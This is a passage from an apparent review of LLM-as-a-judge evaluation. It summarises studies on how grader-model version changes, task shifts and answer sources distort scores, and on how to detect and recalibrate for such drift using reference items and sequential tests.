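Human labels for a fixed set of answers remain usable when the grader changes, so a developer can audit the new model by having it grade the same answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes tools for LLM applications, already recommend this.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls, which a developer would run before the new version grades anything important. It asks three questions in order:

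1. Have the scores bunched together? The check fails the new grader if more than half of the items get the same score, or if the gap between sound and flawed items is below 0.30 standard deviations.
2. Has the order changed? The developer should grade again or keep the old version if the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's rankings do on a repeat run.
3. Have the scores only shifted? The developer should recalibrate if the versions disagree about whether to pass more than 10% of the items.

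The reference items need to include both good and bad work. About 24 items were enough for graders that still worked, but a random set of eight often contained only one kind.

The team then ran the same check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with the same thresholds. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, and the two versions disagreed on whether to pass 12.5% of the reference items, so the team recommended recalibration under its rule. On 220 other proposals, the versions disagreed 33% of the time before recalibration and 19% after. The team also recommended recalibration after a similar test on two DeepSeek models, although there the newer model was more lenient.

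The rule used in these tests left out the second question. The GPT versions' rankings correlated at 0.85 with each other, while repeat runs of the same version correlated at 0.89 and 0.92. By the published criterion, the developer should have graded again instead of recalibrating. Qwen, Gemma and Mistral also failed it. The criterion makes no allowance for chance, so it may be too strict.

The evidence for the thresholds is also limited. Zhang and Yang finalized them after seeing some of the data, and the main experiment covers only three version changes. Results on one task may not apply to another. On 48 pieces of code, half of them with bugs, Mistral 3.2 was much more lenient than 3.1 but still distinguished good code from bad. It gave its most common score 31% of the time. A developer who uses one grader for both proposals and code would need separate reference items for each.

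### Shifts in essay scores

Sunkavalli's preregistered study found equally unpredictable shifts in better-known models. Twelve graders scored 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and all five version changes moved the average score.

| Version change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
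| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see scores fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, with an error of no more than 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. But individual decisions remained unreliable. After the same kind of calibration, Nova Lite still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark.

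A smaller set of essays can detect most shifts. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions detected each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Sunkavalli advises developers to use dated model versions where possible, regrade a fixed set of essays on a schedule, and recalibrate before combining scores from different versions.

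A newer version of a grading model may not be more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases on three sets of answer pairs and found no significant improvement from one release to the next.

### Changes in the task or the answers

A correction can also stop working when the grader stays the same. A fixed grader may agree less with people as the cases it grades change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift." *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found a related problem in graders trained for the job, most of which struggled with answers from models newer than those in their training data.

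Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether score corrections transfer between eight kinds of task, including maths, summaries and code. Thirteen graders estimated the probability that an answer was correct. Corrections fitted on a different task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for corrections fitted to 16 labels from the new task. The two corrections used different formulas, so the new labels may not explain the whole difference. But they also proved that unlabelled answers from the new task can't guarantee a valid correction without further assumptions.

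The correction may also depend on which model wrote the answers. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Gemma 4 31B's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 1.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Random guessing would give 1. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models ranked the less accurate one higher, with high apparent confidence.

### Has the grader changed, or the product?

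When a product's scores fall, the product may have become worse or the grader may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two by mixing human-labelled reference items into the stream of new answers. The reference items never change, so a lasting change in their scores suggests that the grader has changed.

Li simulated a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, which scored answers slightly higher. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs with 200 reference items and one regraded for every five new answers, but in 7% of runs with 50 items and one regraded for every 20. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, it detected the switch in 83% of runs with the larger set.

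Frequent checks need a statistical test that accounts for the repetition. A common method compares recent scores with a baseline at the 5% significance level whenever a new result arrives. Each check adds to the chance of a false alarm, and in Li's simulations this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li instead used a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%, however often the developer checks. It raised false alarms in 3% of runs.
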